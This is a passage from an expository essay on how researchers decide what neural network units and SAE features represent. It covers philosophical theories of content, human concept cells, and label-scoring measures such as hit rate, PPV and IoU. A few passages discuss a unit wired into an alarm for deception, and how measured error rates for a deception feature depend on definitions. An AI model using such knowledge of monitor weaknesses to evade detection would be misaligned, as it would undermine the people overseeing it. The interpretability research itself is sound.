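Intermediate steps are a worse problem for Fodor's theory. Suppose horses and dark cows both activate the unit through an earlier unit that responds to horse-like outlines. If those outlines stopped activating the later unit, horses would stop activating it too. But if horses changed shape, the outlines would still activate it. The link from horses to the unit therefore depends on the link from outlines to the unit, and not the reverse, so the theory gives the unit the content "horse-like outline". That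 label may be more useful to an engineer, but Fodor wanted the content to be "horse".

### What selection or training favoured

The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on air pressure as well as temperature. We still say it measures temperature because that is its function, though someone could use the same column to measure pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers who tie content to function usually hold that a thing's function is what it was selected for, by natural selection or a similar process. If a neuron fires when a rabbit sees a dog and makes it freeze, and rabbits with this neuron survive and leave more offspring as a result, then on this view the neuron's function is to register dogs, and it misfires when a fox sets it off.

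But selection may not determine which description of the neuron's function is correct. Rabbits that freeze at anything resembling a dog survive just as well as rabbits that freeze only at dogs, so perhaps the neuron's function is to register dog look-alikes. Defenders reply that only real dogs eat rabbits. Critics answer that if being eaten is what matters, the neuron should mean "predator". Philosophers call this the indeterminacy problem, and *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes it as a leading reason people came to think the whole approach might be doomed.

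The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that functions can also come from learning. Fodor objected with the example of a pupil who learns to apply a mental symbol to dogs and meets a fox just after the lessons end. The fox triggers the symbol, and would have done so just before the lessons ended too, so we could equally say that the pupil learned "dog or fox". Saying that the teacher meant "dog" relies on the content of the teacher's thoughts, which the theory was supposed to explain.

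Researchers who study networks often have the training data and know the training objective exactly. They can suppress the unit's activation only on dark cows and see whether the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) goes up or down. If it goes down, the response was increasing the loss and training failed to remove it, which makes the response look like a mistake. If it goes up, the response was helping to reduce the loss. For the neuron that responds to several kinds of text, each response probably helps predict the next word, in which case none is a mistake and "Korean" is an incomplete label. If no dark cows appeared in training, the test can't show whether the response is a mistake, and Fodor's objection applies in full.

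A language model usually goes through several rounds of training with different objectives, so a unit's function may change. An SAE feature has a separate history, because it comes from the SAE's training and not the model's. Landau and Keren also discuss Swampman, Donald Davidson's imaginary duplicate of a person, created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has the right internal organisation but no history, so on a strict historical theory its states represent nothing. The philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that this is true at first, but argues that Swampman's states could acquire content as it learned from feedback.

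### What the rest of the system does with it

Another approach is to look at the effects of a state. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau gives the example of vervet monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. On this theory, the calls mean leopard, eagle and snake because those are the predators the responses suit. Other things might cause a monkey to give the leopard call, but the call is true only when running into a tree is the right response.

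Suppose a unit activates for both horses and dark cows. To work out what it represents, a researcher would compare how later layers use its activation in each case. If the activation pushes the output towards "horse" both times, the network is treating the cow as a horse. But the later layers might combine this unit with others that respond to horns or darkness, and correctly output "cow". Then the network has made no mistake, and the unit may represent something broader, such as a large four-legged animal.

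How a system uses a state also limits how many things the state can represent. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. People who navigate with the map don't use that information, so the map doesn't represent the ink. Networks contain a lot of such information. Barez and colleagues note that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticises probing on similar grounds. A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the activations. It relies on what the activations correlate with, and researchers only sometimes add an experiment to test what the activations do.

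### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into tests. The starting point is a system that performs a task, which Harding defines as a set of inputs plus a measure of how good each output is. A pattern of activations represents a property of the inputs if:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
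- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding offers these as building blocks that most philosophical theories share, not as a strict definition. The test for information is whether a probe can predict the property on inputs it wasn't trained on.

The test for whether a network uses information about a property is to remove that information from the activations, leave everything else in them unchanged, and see whether performance gets worse. Removing the information is hard because nobody knows how the later layers decode the property. Harding therefore requires the edit to reduce the information available to every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. A probe might count as plausible if it is linear and no larger than necessary. It is also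 hard to leave everything else unchanged, because the same activations carry information about many properties and an edit aimed at one may damage another.

Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a language model, BERT, that judges whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. On Harding's account, an activation is incorrect if it leads the later layers to process the input as though the input had a property it lacks. This usually makes performance worse, and the activation counts as incorrect because of this bad behaviour.

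Harding stipulates the task instead of deriving it from facts about the network, so whether an activation counts as an error can depend on the task chosen. Activating on a dark cow is an error if the task is to name animals, but not if the task is to keep a self-driving car from hitting livestock.

Yetman's conditions for representation require that the state carry information the system can exploit, and that exploiting it enable robust behaviour related to the property, with the state playing a causal role. They don't include misrepresentation. Yetman also denies that representations must explain success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but still has a map. This seems right, and it suggests that Harding's test for use should be revised to count a change in the relevant behaviour when the information is removed, even if performance doesn't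 fall.

### Error and the choice of a simpler model

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect these criteria to causal abstraction. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a network if the model's variables correspond to parts of the network and intervening on those parts has the effects the model predicts.

Their example is a task with two pairs of pictures, such as two shapes and two faces. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. A simple model has one variable for whether the shapes match, another for whether the facial expressions match, and a third that compares the two. The faces variable carries information about the faces, and the model uses it to get the answer. This variable can also be wrong. If both faces are smiling and someone sets it to "different", the answer flips. Geiger and others had earlier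 found this structure in a trained network, but only after rotating a layer's activation space, so the variables did not line up with sets of neurons.

Suppose a network follows the simple model except on one pair of different faces, which it processes as a match. We would naturally say that it misrepresents that pair. But a model with a variable for "the faces match, or they are this odd pair" fits the network on every input. This is the disjunction problem again, because choosing the model that fits exactly means choosing the disjunction. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation is possible only if there is some reason to prefer a simpler abstraction that fits less well. They suggest that simpler models may predict better, or that a larger system may treat the odd answer as an error and correct it.

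Some such preference is unavoidable. Geiger and colleagues report a proof that, under mild conditions, every network implements every algorithm if there is no limit on how one maps the network onto the algorithm. They recommend judging explanations partly by how well they predict behaviour on new inputs. For example, a child who has learned the general rule should also manage with arrows in place of faces.

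Predicting the unit's activity is a good reason to ignore a single odd pair, but a weaker reason to ignore cows on dark nights, because the unit regularly responds to them. The label "horse or cow on a dark night" is only slightly longer than "horse" and predicts the unit's activity better. If the unit's responses to cows are errors, it must be because of what the unit is for.

### Do single units represent human concepts at all?

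All this assumes that a single unit has content, which Freiesleben (2023) doubts in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. For part of a network to represent a concept, Freiesleben requires that it activate along with the concept and play the concept's role in the network's predictions, so that removing or manipulating the part changes that role. Freiesleben finds the evidence for both requirements, which comes from image classifiers of 2017 and 2018, weak.

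The studies took the region of an image where a unit was most active and the region where people had marked a concept, and divided their overlap by the total area the two regions covered. The researchers counted any score above 4% as a match, and even the best examples scored only about 30%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". Removing units reduced performance on the affected class by around 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

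If the two regions are the same size, 30% means that 46% of each lies inside the other, so the match is better than the number suggests. At the 4% threshold, only about 8% of each region lies inside the other, which makes that threshold hard to defend. The removals are also ambiguous, because if 37 units respond to airplanes, losing one shouldn't matter much. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 would also do little, but cites no experiment that tried it.

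The argument also casts doubt mainly on neurons and similar built-in parts, so it is narrower than its conclusion suggests, at least if directions in activation space count as units. Freiesleben accepts that networks learn some human concepts, partly because researchers have found directions that separate images with a concept from images without it, and that change the predictions when added. In one classifier, adding the direction for the colour red affected the prediction "fire engine". Since then, the Golden Gate Bridge feature has partly met both requirements, though steering a feature upwards doesn't show what the model would lose without it.

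### When a false alarm counts against a label

If a unit labelled "horse" activates on a dark cow, the label may be too narrow, or the label may be right and the network may have made an error. Later layers may also still distinguish the cow from a horse, in which case nothing has gone wrong. The false-alarm rate is the same in each case, so choosing between them requires an account of the unit's function, based on training, the later layers or a task the researcher stipulates.

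The researcher can also supply the function, as with the column of mercury. If a company connects a unit to an alarm for deception, the unit's job is now to detect deception, whatever it does in the model. Every activation without deception is then a fault in the alarm, but not necessarily in the model. Such an activation counts against "deception" as a description of what the unit does in the model only if the model's use of the unit, or the training that produced it, gives the unit the function of detecting deception.

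## Evidence from presenting concept inputs

### The Jennifer Aniston cells

The best-known concept-input test was an experiment on human brain cells. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, studied eight epilepsy patients whose surgeons had put electrodes deep in their brains to find where the seizures started. The electrodes also picked up the firing of individual cells in and around the hippocampus, a region important for memory.

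In a screening session, each patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of which the researchers had picked after interviewing the patient. The researchers noted which pictures made a cell fire. In a later session, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had made a cell fire, mixed with other pictures. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each time.

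One patient's hippocampus contained a cell that fired at all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself. It produced about five spikes per showing and almost none at rest, and it responded very weakly or not at all to the other 80 pictures, including those of Aniston with Brad Pitt. A suitable threshold on its firing gave a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0. Another patient had a cell that responded to photographs and a drawing of Halle Berry, to Berry dressed as Catwoman and to the written name "Halle Berry", but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. The inputs that made this cell fire have so little in common visually that it can't have been responding to a simple pattern in the image.

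Of the 993 cells or small groups of cells in the study, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing. One group responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the researchers counted the two buildings as one. If they had scored responses by what the pictures showed instead of what the patient believed, the responses to the temple would have counted as false alarms rather than hits.

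### What the patients never saw

The Aniston cell separated 87 pictures perfectly, but the patient could recognise many thousands of other things. Quian Quiroga and colleagues cautioned that they had shown only a tiny fraction of the possible pictures. They also noted that they had needed very little time to find pictures that made cells fire, which suggests that each cell responds to more than one thing.

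*Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) analysed sessions with an average of 42 cells and 88 pictures. Suppose a patient recognises 20,000 things and each cell responds to exactly one of them. The chance that a given cell responds to one of the 88 pictures is then 88/20,000, or 0.44%. With 42 cells, we would expect to find a responsive cell in about one in every five or six sessions. The actual average was 7.9 responsive cells per session.

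Waydo and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate what fraction of all recognisable things a cell responds to. One cell's responses give only a rough estimate. If a cell fires at 1 picture out of 100, and every fraction a was equally likely beforehand, then the probability of a is proportional to a(1 − a)⁹⁹. This is highest at 1%, but 3% is still about 40% as likely. Waydo and colleagues therefore combined data from 1,425 cells in 34 sessions, including cells that never responded, and estimated an average of 0.54%. If adults recognise 10,000 to 30,000 objects, the average cell responds to 50 to 150 of them.

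They regard this as an upper bound, partly because they showed patients familiar things, which may activate more cells than unfamiliar ones. The estimate also assumes the cells identify things. If the cells instead signal how familiar or recent something is, each might respond to only a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is tracking at the time.

Magyar and Collins (2014) found in *Two-population model for MTL neurons* that a model in which every cell responds to the same fraction of things fits the data very badly. For the hippocampus, a model with two groups fits well, with 7% of cells responding to about 2.6% of things and the other 93% to only about 0.1%. On these figures, about 86% of the cells that respond to exactly one picture out of 100 belong to the more selective group. But even those cells would respond to 10 to 30 things out of 10,000 to 30,000. Magyar and Collins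 doubt that anyone can test directly whether a cell responds to only one concept, because the patient would have to see a large fraction of everything they know.

Researchers have since found other things that these cells respond to. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston cell also fired at a picture of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) describe a cell that responded to photographs of the actor Mr. T and to his written name. It also responded to Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in *Rocky* films. They think the cell reflects an association that the patient had learned. A rival theory is that some such cells respond to visual features that several faces share. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that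 the study behind this theory showed each picture only once and set a low threshold for a response. Both theories predict that the cell will respond to pictures of Mr. T, so showing more of them would not help decide between the theories.

A short list of pictures can also make a cell look unselective. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* notes that any unresponsive cell in the study might have proved to be a concept cell if the right picture had been shown.

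Researchers can show a neural network far more inputs than they could show a human patient in the time available, but they still have to choose which concepts to test. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looked for single-concept neurons in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. The data were emergency patients' records, and the concepts were diagnostic codes. Knauer and Rodner scored each neuron by the share of its total association with the codes that came from a single code. The highest score was 0.73, so they found no neuron that responded almost exclusively to one code. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), a follow-up that used a slightly different score, found that less than 1% of neurons had a statistically significant and selective association with any code.

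These scores depend on the list of concepts. If a neuron's association is 0.2 with one code and 0.1 with each of two others, it scores 0.5. Removing one of those two from the list raises the score to 0.67, though the neuron hasn't changed. For the same reason, Knauer and colleagues got higher scores with 24 broad diagnosis categories than with several hundred detailed ones.

### Choosing inputs and reading the strongest activations

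Researchers mostly label units in neural networks in one of two ways. In the concept-input test, they present inputs that contain the concept, which they collect or have another model generate, and measure how often the unit activates (the hit rate). In the other, they run a large dataset through the network, sort the inputs by how strongly they activate the unit, and read the top ten or twenty. If 19 of the top 20 contain the concept, the positive predictive value (PPV) is 95%, but only for the strongest activations.

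For example, a dataset might contain 100,000 texts, of which 5,000 mention dogs, and a unit might be active on 2,000 of the 100,000. Someone reads the 20 texts with the strongest activations, finds that they all mention dogs, and labels the unit "dogs". The PPV for those 20 texts is 100%, but over all 2,000 activations it could be as low as 1%, since the other 1,980 texts might not mention dogs. The hit rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 40%, because the unit is active on at least 20 and at most 2,000 of the 5,000 texts that mention dogs.

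If someone writes 100 new texts about dogs and 35 of them activate the unit, then 35% is a reasonable estimate of the hit rate, at least for texts of that kind. This test doesn't show what else activates the unit. Weak activations also may not resemble strong ones, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature shows.

### The many meanings of neuron 221

A PPV taken from the strongest activations also depends on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes neuron 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, those that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and described a historical event. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Anyone who used only one of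 these datasets would have found a convincing label for the neuron.

Many other neurons behaved the same way. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly or a random selection. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, but in only 14% of the random sets. However, the patterns changed from one dataset to another, with an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four datasets.

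Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions in BERT's activation space, and annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 82% of the resulting sets of sentences. There is no reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept, so a clear pattern among the strongest activations is very weak evidence that a unit represents one. The researchers propose that these patterns appear because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close neighbours and have something in common. The four datasets occupy different regions of the space, so the furthest sentences in each are about different things.

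"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" recommends using several datasets. Merging them and reading the top ten sentences would often not help. In 62% of comparisons between two datasets, all of one dataset's top-ten activations were higher than the other's, so that dataset would have supplied every sentence. Checking whether a pattern holds in each dataset separately is more informative, and few patterns do. The frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily with a given neuron's activation in 23% to 30% of cases in any one dataset, but in only 1.9% of cases in all four.

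### GPT-4's labels on new sentences

In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They scored each label by the correlation between the activations GPT-4 predicted from it and the neuron's actual activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the best labels, all of which scored at least 0.8.

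They measured both the hit rate and the PPV:

- For the hit rate, another language model, GPT-3.5, listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each into a sentence. The researchers counted how many activated the neuron.
- For the PPV, they searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each word fitted the label.

The average hit rate was 64% and the average PPV was 50%. A neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and also on a sentence about Philadelphia that mentioned no day. A neuron for four-digit years responded to 1959 but not to 2003. GPT-4's labels still did better than labels paired with neurons at random, scoring 0.56 rather than zero on F1, which combines the hit rate and PPV. Among these 300, GPT-4's own scores didn't predict which labels were better,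 as their correlation with F1 was −0.1.

Huang and colleagues explain how a poor label can get a high score. GPT-4's score came from ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. For example, a neuron might activate only on "2000" but have the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about "2001", but the score can reflect this only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance that any of the five does is about 0.5%. A concept-input test would catch the mistake because half the test sentences would contain "2001".

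A concept may be spread over several neurons, so they also tried predicting from groups of neurons with similar labels. Groups of 16 reached an F1 of 0.73, but groups of 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69, which suggests that the labels contributed little at that group size. They also tested whether the model used the neurons as the labels implied. For example, they gave it the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replaced the activation of a neuron labelled as representing years with its value on another year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the model used the neurons this way.

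### The "pets" neuron

By 2025, there were at least 18 ways to score a unit's label, counting standard statistics that researchers could easily have applied. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that nearly all of these methods have the same form. They compare the unit's activation on each input with a record of whether the concept is present in that input, according to people, a dataset's labels or another model. The methods differ mainly in the formula that turns this comparison into a score.

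They call the hit rate "precision" and the PPV "recall", as Huang and colleagues do, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the unit will be active. Other papers treat the unit as a detector for the concept, like a medical test for a disease, and swap the two names. A reported precision of 95% could therefore be either the hit rate or the PPV.

Their main example has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the first three and no others, so the right label is "pet". The scores for four possible labels are:

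| Label | Images it fits | Hit rate | PPV | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 2 | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| "cat" | 1 | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| "pet" | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "animal" | 6 | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Every dog, cat and other pet activates the unit, so the hit rate is 100% for "dog", "cat" and "pet". A concept-input test therefore can't tell these labels apart, just as it couldn't tell "scarlet" from "red". The PPV can't rule out labels that are too broad, such as "animal", because everything that activates the unit is both a pet and an animal. Reading the strongest activations has the same limitation.

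Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of inputs that have the concept and activate the unit by the number that do either. Only "pet" scores 100%, because a label's score falls if any inputs have the concept without activating the unit or activate the unit without having the concept.

### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests for measures. Both start from a unit with a correct label and then spoil the list that records where the concept is:

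- The **Missing Labels Test** erases half of the places where the list has the concept, chosen at random. The result is like a label that is too narrow, such as "dog" for a pets neuron.
- The **Extra Labels Test** marks the concept as present on enough random inputs to double the total. The result is like a label that is too broad, such as "animal".

A good measure should give the spoiled list a lower score in both tests. To pass, a measure had to lower the score by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units.

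Suppose a concept occurs in 100 of 10,000 inputs and a unit is active on exactly those 100. The Missing Labels Test erases 50 of the labels. The 50 inputs that are still labeled all activate the unit, so the hit rate stays at 1, but the PPV falls to 0.5 because only 50 of the 100 inputs that activate the unit are labeled. The Extra Labels Test adds 100 false labels to the original 100. Only half of the 200 labeled inputs activate the unit, so the hit rate falls to 0.5, but the PPV stays at 1. The IoU falls to 0.5 in both tests.

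They ran the tests on simulated units like this one and on real units in image and language models, including neurons in final and hidden layers. The 18 measures fall into these groups:

| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | F1 score, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) |
| Too kind to narrow labels | Hit rate, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, difference in mean activation |
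| Too kind to broad labels | PPV, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation and rank correlation on "top-and-random" samples |
| Fail both tests | Accuracy, rank correlation |
| Unclear | Weighted pointwise mutual information, inverse AUPRC |

On real units, the PPV never fell in the Extra Labels Test. The hit rate fell for 46% of units in the Missing Labels Test, about as many as expected by chance. Erasing labels at random leaves the hit rate the same on average, so it goes down slightly for some units and up for others.

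The five measures that pass are closely related. F1 is the harmonic mean of the hit rate and the PPV, and it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). AUPRC summarises how the hit rate and PPV trade off as the threshold changes. Correlation compares the two lists without first sorting activations into active and inactive. Cosine similarity does the same but doesn't subtract the averages, so adding a constant to all of a unit's activations changes the score, which is why Oikarinen and colleagues are wary of it.

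Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. Accuracy, for instance, is the share of inputs on which the label and the unit agree. If a concept occurs in 10 of 10,000 inputs and a label misses half of them, the two still agree on 9,995, so accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995. AUC is the chance that the label fits a random active input better than a random inactive one, with ties counting half. For a unit that is active on one input in 10,000, doubling the number of inputs the label fits lowers the AUC from 1 to about 0.99995, even though half of those inputs don't activate the unit. This is a serious problem for SAE features, which researchers train to be active rarely.

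Top-and-random sampling, which was used for GPT-4's scores, creates a similar problem. Ordinary correlation passes both tests, but it fails the Extra Labels Test when half the sample consists of the unit's strongest activations. Such a sample contains few inputs that would show a label is too broad, so the score behaves much like a PPV. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why Huang and colleagues found such weak labels among the highest-scoring ones. Rank correlation on such samples did even worse, and Oikarinen and colleagues list Anthropic's two SAE papers, *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity*, as using it.

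A real label that is too broad covers a related category, such as all animals, rather than a scattering of unrelated inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the Extra Labels Test with real broader categories and got almost the same results.

They also tested how well each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones on units whose concepts they already knew, mostly the final neurons of classifiers. Out of a perfect score of 1, correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU 0.81 each. The hit rate averaged 0.80, almost as high as F1, and the PPV averaged 0.67. So the hit rate's failure to rule out labels that are too narrow may not matter much when most of the wrong labels are for different concepts altogether. It matters when the alternatives include narrower versions of the right label, which is common when someone is labelling an unfamiliar unit.

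Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, since even the label "whatever makes it fire" gets a perfect IoU. The tests also concern only what activates a unit. Oikarinen and colleagues consider a unit's effect on the output equally important, but their framework doesn't cover it.

### Why generated inputs favour narrow labels

Researchers now commonly use a language or image model to generate the concept inputs. This is convenient for rare concepts, but Oikarinen and colleagues point out that it introduces the Missing Labels problem into the data. The researcher labels the generated inputs as containing the concept and typically labels everything in an ordinary comparison dataset as not containing it, even though some of those ordinary inputs do.

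A researcher might test the label "poodle" for the pets neuron with 100 generated pictures of poodles and 10,000 ordinary photographs, 300 of which show pets. If the neuron is active on all 100 poodles and on those 300 photographs, the hit rate is 100% and the apparent false-alarm rate is 3% (300 out of 10,000). The label "pet", tested with 100 generated pictures of assorted pets and the same photographs, gets the same two rates. Even IoU is the same for both labels, at 100 out of 400. The 300 photographs of pets count as false alarms for "pet", the correct label, because the researcher has marked them as containing no pets.

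Studies that use generated inputs have mostly relied on measures such as inverse AUC and the difference in mean activation. These scores change little when some inputs that contain the concept aren't marked as containing it, so a correct description of the unit can still score well. But they also drop little when the description is too narrow.

The remedy is to check which ordinary inputs contain the concept. If all 300 ordinary photographs that activate the neuron show pets, and 10 of them show poodles, the PPV on ordinary photographs is 100% for "pet" and 3% for "poodle". Huang and colleagues take this approach, measuring the hit rate on generated sentences and the PPV on existing text. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that people could judge the PPV instead, or that a model could check every input for the concept, including the ordinary ones.

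Researchers often use weaker measures, in large part because these take less work. Measuring the PPV only requires judging inputs that activate the unit, while most other measures also require judging inputs that don't. If a concept is rare, nearly all of those extra judgments will be "no", and a few mistaken "yes" answers can outnumber the real cases. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no study with human judges that had used a measure that passes both tests. One way to reduce the work is to sample strong activations more heavily than the rest and then weight the results to correct for the imbalance. The usual top-and-random scores omit this correction.

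## Evidence from sampling everything that activates a unit

A researcher can run a large amount of ordinary data through the network, record every activation of the unit, weak or strong, and measure what share of them occur where the concept is present. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV) over all activations, and it is the evidence needed to claim that the unit responds mainly to the concept. The researcher doesn't have to guess beforehand what else might activate the unit. If a unit labelled "Korean" also responds to HTTP requests, and the data contain plenty of both, HTTP requests will turn up in the sample.

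No sample can prove that a unit activates only on a concept, but a larger sample rules out more exceptions. Suppose someone checks 1,000 random activations and finds the concept every time. If 0.3% of all activations lacked the concept, this result would still occur 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Smaller samples show much less. Bricken and colleagues looked at ten random examples that strongly activated a feature for DNA sequences, and all ten were DNA. That would happen 5% of the time even if 26% of the strong activations were on something else.

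### Four percentages for one unit

Weak activations often far outnumber strong ones, so the share that fits a label depends on how one samples and averages. Suppose a unit is active on 10,000 tokens:

| Activation | Tokens | Tokens with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 900 (10%) |
| 5 | 900 | 540 (60%) |
| 10 | 100 | 100 (100%) |

These numbers support four different answers:

- Among the strongest activations, the share is 100%.
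- If the researcher samples each level equally and averages the results, it is 57%.
- If each activation counts in proportion to its strength, it is 4,600 out of 14,500, or 32%.
- If every activation counts the same, it is 1,540 out of 10,000, or 15%.

Bricken and colleagues thought their earlier work had relied too much on the strongest activations, so they divided each unit's activation range into 11 intervals and sampled equally from each. One author then scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where a score above 8 meant quite interpretable. Examples from stronger intervals fitted the labels better than those from weaker ones. This method shows how the fit changes with activation strength, but an average over the intervals will be higher than the PPV if most activations are weak and the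 weak ones fit worse.

A later post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series, describes a score that weights each example by its activation divided by the feature's maximum activation. An example at a tenth of the maximum therefore counts a tenth as much as one at the maximum.

### The Arabic script feature

Arabic script is a convenient concept to test because a computer can recognise it. Bricken and colleagues gave each token or string s the score

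log [P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)]

where P(s | Arabic script) is how common the string is in Arabic-script text and P(s) is how common it is in the whole dataset. They call this score a proxy for the concept. If a string is equally common in both, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. If it occurs only in Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of tokens, the ratio is 1/0.0013, or about 770, and the score is about 6.6 (using natural logarithms).

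The feature's PPV of 81% means that an Arabic token is about 3,300 times as likely to activate it as a non-Arabic token. Even where the feature is barely active, 25% of the tokens are Arabic, which is about 190 times the share in the data as a whole. So the weakest activations are still associated with Arabic, but they are poor evidence that a particular token is Arabic.

To account for Arabic tokens on which the feature is inactive, Bricken and colleagues also measured the correlation between the feature and the proxy over 40 million tokens and found it was 0.74. For a rare concept and a unit that is either on or off, the correlation is close to the square root of the product of the hit rate and the PPV. With a PPV of 81%, a correlation of 0.74 would mean a hit rate of about 68%. This estimate is rough because the feature's activation also varies in strength.

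Other features are active in some of the places the main feature misses. In the random examples, the main feature was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", and another feature specific to Arabic script was active in exactly those places. When the model splits an Arabic character into several tokens, the main feature activates only on the last token, while another feature activates on the first. The model's response to Arabic script is spread over several features, so any one feature's hit rate understates it.

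A low correlation can also result from a flawed proxy. For base64, a way of writing binary data as text, the correlation was only 0.38. Bricken and colleagues think this is mostly because their proxy also counted hexadecimal strings, which have a feature of their own. The correlation for the DNA feature was higher, at 0.8, and most of the feature's disagreements with the proxy were on real DNA that the proxy missed, such as sequences containing spaces. Even DNA is hard to define well enough for this test, so measured error rates for something like deception will depend heavily on how the researcher defines it.

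### The Golden Gate Bridge feature below its maximum

No list of characters can identify references to a bridge. Templeton and colleagues therefore had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations on this scale:

- **0:** the label is completely irrelevant to the text.
- **1:** the label is only vaguely related, or relates to a part of the text that isn't near the activation.
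- **2:** the label is loosely related to the words at the activation, or related to words nearby.
- **3:** the label cleanly identifies the words at the activation.

They also checked some of the grades by hand. The grades were high for the strongest activations and fell as the activations weakened, and three other features showed the same pattern. For example, a feature for transit infrastructure activated weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

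*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that weak activations are common. It says that in the median text where the feature is active, the bridge is "irrelevant" by Anthropic's own scale. It estimates by eye from a graph that fewer than 10% of activations are strong enough for the label to describe them well. It compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", which fits only an extreme case.

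If the critique's reading of the graph is correct, the feature isn't mainly about the bridge when every activation counts equally. It could still be very good at telling references to the bridge from other text. Suppose one token in a million refers to the bridge, and the feature is active on all of these and on one in 100,000 of the other tokens. In a million tokens, it would then be active on one reference to the bridge and about ten other tokens, for a PPV of 9%. References to the bridge would be 100,000 times as likely to activate the feature as other tokens, a much higher ratio than for Arabic script. The Arabic script feature has the higher PPV in this example because its concept is 1,300 times as common.

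Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons why weak activations fit the label less well. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, or the feature might respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ones, such as other San Francisco landmarks. In those cases, the weak activations are part of what the feature does, and a complete label would include them. Alternatively, the SAE might separate features imperfectly, or features with overlapping directions might interfere with one another, in which case many weak activations are noise. The label might also be slightly wrong. All of these could produce the same grades, so grading more activations wouldn't distinguish between them.

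### Whether weak activations matter

Templeton and colleagues respond to worries about weak activations by arguing that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most and that the weak ones can be rounded to zero. Both replies accept that the feature is active on other things, so neither supports the claim that it is active only on its concept.

The first reply supports defining "mainly" by strength instead of by count. But even if each strong activation has more effect than each weak one, the weak ones may have more effect in total because there are so many of them. In the table above, activations of 1 make up 62% of the unit's total activation. If only 10% of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations fit the label, those would have to be at least nine times as strong as the rest, on average, to make up half the total. That is possible for a feature with a few very strong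 activations, but it would have to be measured. A comment under the critique proposes dividing the total activation on references to the bridge by the total activation on everything.

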